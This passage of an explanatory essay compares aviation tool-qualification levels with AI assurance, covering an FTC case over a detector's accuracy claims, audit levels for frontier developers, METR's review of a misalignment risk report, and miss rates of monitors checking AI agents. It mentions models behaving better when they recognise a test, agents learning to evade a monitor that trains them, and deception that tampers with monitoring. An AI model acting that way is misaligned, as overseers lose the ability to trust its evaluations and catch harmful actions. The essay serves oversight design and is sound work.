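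If the analyser replaces only that part of the review, it is a TQL-5 tool. The team writes down what it needs the analyser to find, then shows that the analyser finds it in the team's own working environment. The team doesn't have to know how the seller built the analyser. It doesn't need a separate qualification plan either, as FAS's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) explains.

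Some months later, the analyser reports no overflow in one part of the program, so the team decides to skip some of the tests that feed extreme values into that part. The analyser is now a TQL-4 tool, because its result justifies dropping a different check. The team needs evidence of how the seller specified and tested the analyser, and may need the seller's help to get it. FAS adds that at this level the programs used to build or test the analyser must also be qualified if nobody verifies their output.

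The analyser is the same in both cases, and the stricter level applies only because the team decided to rely on it more. The EU's classes for security products, by contrast, depend on a product's core function, so a firewall is in the same class whether or not the customer has other defences.

The standards for industrial equipment and cars use similar logic. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, separates tools that can at worst miss a fault from tools whose output ends up in the running program. The car standard, ISO 26262, classifies a tool by whether a fault in it could introduce or miss an error, and by how likely someone is to notice. It treats missing an error as seriously as introducing one. But a tool needs no qualification if other checks would almost certainly expose its mistake, so here too the demands rise as other checks disappear.

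### The Workado case

Nobody has to show that an AI-text detector is reliable before a school or publisher relies on it. In the United States, a buyer's main protection is the law against deceptive advertising, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces.

In April 2025 the FTC announced a case against Workado, which had advertised its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. Workado had said it developed the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to work well only on academic writing.

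Workado settled, and the FTC made the settlement order final that August. The order bars the company from making claims about the detector's accuracy unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. Workado must keep that evidence, email customers about the settlement, and send the FTC a compliance report after a year and annually for three more years. It paid no fine, though breaking the order could lead to one.

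The order would have prevented the original claim, because Workado would have had to test the detector on general text to support a figure for general text. An aircraft maker does much the same for a TQL-5 tool, but it tests the tool before relying on it. Workado's customers had been relying on the detector for some time before the FTC acted.

But the order doesn't require the detector to be accurate. Workado could keep selling it as 53% accurate, or say nothing about accuracy. Another company could sell an equally inaccurate detector and stay within the law by keeping its advertising vague.

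A truthful accuracy figure can also mislead. Suppose a journal screens 1,000 abstracts, 50 of them rewritten by AI, with a detector that almost never flags human writing but misses 45.2% of AI rewrites, as Pangram did on health-science abstracts. The detector would label nearly all of the 950 human abstracts correctly and catch about 27 of the 50 AI rewrites. It would be right about 977 times in 1,000, so its seller could truthfully advertise an accuracy of almost 98%, the figure Workado used, even though the tool misses nearly half of the AI rewrites. If half the abstracts were AI-rewritten, the same tool's accuracy would be about 77%.

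A law could fix this by making sellers publish the two error rates separately and say what text they tested the detector on. That would help a journal's editor, but it would do less for an author whose paper is wrongly flagged, because the author didn't buy the product or read the advertisement. Protecting the author takes a rule about how the editor may use the result, such as requiring a person to look at other evidence before rejecting a paper.

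### Illinois's audits and the four assurance levels

Lawmakers have started to require outside checks on AI developers as well as on their products. From 2028, large frontier developers in Illinois must have an audit every year by auditors who are independent of the developer. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls this the first such requirement in any state. How far the public can rely on the findings will depend largely on what the auditors get to see.

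*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Every audit report would state its level, so readers would know which kinds of problem the auditor could have found.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Time and rough cost | Problems it should find | Problems it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Use of the model through its normal interface, safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between company documents and actual practice |
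| AAL-2 | Some access to the model's internals, logs, safety arguments and staff in several departments | Months, $1 million or more | Carelessness, and test results picked because they look good | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Full access to models, and authority to examine any decision | Years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Deception that tampers with the monitoring itself |
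| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It judged in January 2026 that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. Several of its authors work for organisations that could do such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they may benefit if the law makes companies hire auditors. The cost estimates, which the paper calls very uncertain, suggest that a large developer could easily afford more than the minimum. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that Illinois counts as large.

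A recent failure at Anthropic shows how much the level of an audit can matter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for 11 months, until April 2026, the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in August. Measuring the classifiers' error rate would not have revealed it. An AAL-1 auditor would have tested the classifiers, probably found that they worked well, and had no reason to ask whether they were switched on everywhere. An AAL-2 auditor, who compares written policy with practice, might have found the gap, but only by sampling contractor traffic.

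A yearly audit can also go out of date quickly. The paper warns that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. It proposes that each finding list the conditions it depends on, such as a model version, and lapse when one of them changes. Aviation's rules are similar in that engineers qualify a particular version of a tool for a particular use.

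### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its assessment on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public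 version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The doubt about methods is the most serious of these criticisms, because it affects how much weight a reassuring result deserves. Suppose there is a 10% chance, before testing, that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. If the assessment would detect the tendency nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If it would detect the tendency only three times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 7%. Both assessments would produce the same clean report, so a reader would need to know their detection rates to tell which one to trust.

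Detection rates are hard to measure for this kind of fault because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in March, when it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, was over this possibility (METR, 2026). Anthropic's August report lists it among its limitations. It is also hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests, as the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra thinks that talk of "auditing" is premature while companies make no standardised claims about risk that an outsider could prove wrong.

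METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic, that current models have limited ability, will also get weaker with time because each new release may be more capable. Once developers can no longer cite limited ability, they will have to rely on the safeguards and tests that METR found inadequate.

The review was a fairly light check. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did no testing of their own, so in that respect the review fell short even of AAL-1. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

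### Auditors' access and independence

METR got much more access for its next assessment, on how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. But in the report METR published in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material.

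This is probably a fair exchange, since an auditor who sees only public evidence adds little. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't examine, so METR's independence matters more than it would if everything were public.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

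METR's October review is some evidence against the first objection, because a captured auditor would be unlikely to call its subject's report far from adequate. The second objection still stands, because a company can respond to harsh findings by not inviting the auditor back, and the auditor knows this from the start. Illinois's law should reduce that problem, since large developers will have to be audited, but a developer that can choose its auditor could still look for a more lenient one.

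*Frontier AI Auditing* borrows several remedies from finance. Payment must not depend on the findings, and a lead auditor should own no shares in the company. People who move between a developer and an auditor should wait before working on that developer's audit. An auditor should also avoid depending on one client for much of its income. Other industries often cap that share at 10% or 15%, but according to the paper, such a cap is unlikely to work with so few frontier developers to audit. None of these rules covers friendships or shared offices, and a strict ban on those might exclude many of the people who understand the technology.

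### Applying aviation's grades to AI monitors

AdaCore explains that fields outside aviation can adopt DO-330 by writing their own criteria and deciding when each level applies. An AI regulator could do the same, and much of aviation's reasoning would carry over.

A company might use a monitor to read each change its AI agents make to its software and flag the suspicious ones. If engineers still review every change, the company hasn't dropped any other check because of the monitor, and there is little reason to regulate the monitor's reliability. If unflagged changes go live without human review, the monitor has replaced that review and should have to meet a higher standard. The standard should be highest if the company also uses the monitor's verdicts to train the next agent. An agent rewarded whenever the monitor approves its work may learn to write harmful changes that the monitor can't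 recognise, so the monitor's mistakes end up in the product, like those of a tool that writes flight code.

The evidence is harder to transfer to monitors because "suspicious", unlike overflow, has no exact definition. An analyser also normally gives the same answer each time it runs on the same code, whereas even a good monitor will miss some bad changes. A rule for monitors would need to set a maximum miss rate, and the company would have to estimate the actual rate from a sample.

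The sample needn't be large. If a monitor catches all of 300 randomly chosen harmful changes, the company can be about 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of such changes. A monitor with a 1% miss rate would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). But this holds only if the 300 resemble the harmful changes that agents will make in practice. Testers usually have to invent their examples, and agents may fail in ways that no tester imagined.

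The monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if a company builds both from the same model. If the agent deletes a backup because it fails to recognize what the file is for, a monitor that makes the same error will approve the deletion.

Suppose the agents make 100 harmful changes in a year, and the monitor missed 10% of harmful changes in testing. The company would expect it to miss about 10. But if 50 of the harmful changes come from misunderstandings that the monitor shares, and it misses 80% of those and 10% of the rest, it will miss 45. That is more than four times what the company expected, even though the test result was accurate for the examples in the test.

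Spot checks would not reliably expose the problem. If engineers reviewed a random 1% of the changes, they would have about a 36% chance of seeing any of the 45, and they might not recognise it. Focusing the reviews on risky changes, such as deletions and changes to passwords, would work better.

For the most critical software, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to do much of the checking, so that the author and the checker are less likely to make the same mistake. The nearest equivalent for AI is a monitor built from another developer's model. This should help, but two models trained on similar text may still miss some of the same mistakes, so the company would have to measure how often they fail on the same cases. The best test cases are mistakes that the agent has made and that people found some other way, such as through a customer's complaint.

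The miss rate therefore depends on both the monitor and the agent it checks. A seller can't advertise a single rate, because the rate may change when a customer connects a different agent or either developer releases a new version. Often only the customer can measure it, and the natural time to require the measurement is when the customer wants to stop human review. A small company with few recorded mistakes to test on might have to keep paying its reviewers for longer, but it would also have the least evidence that the monitor could replace them.
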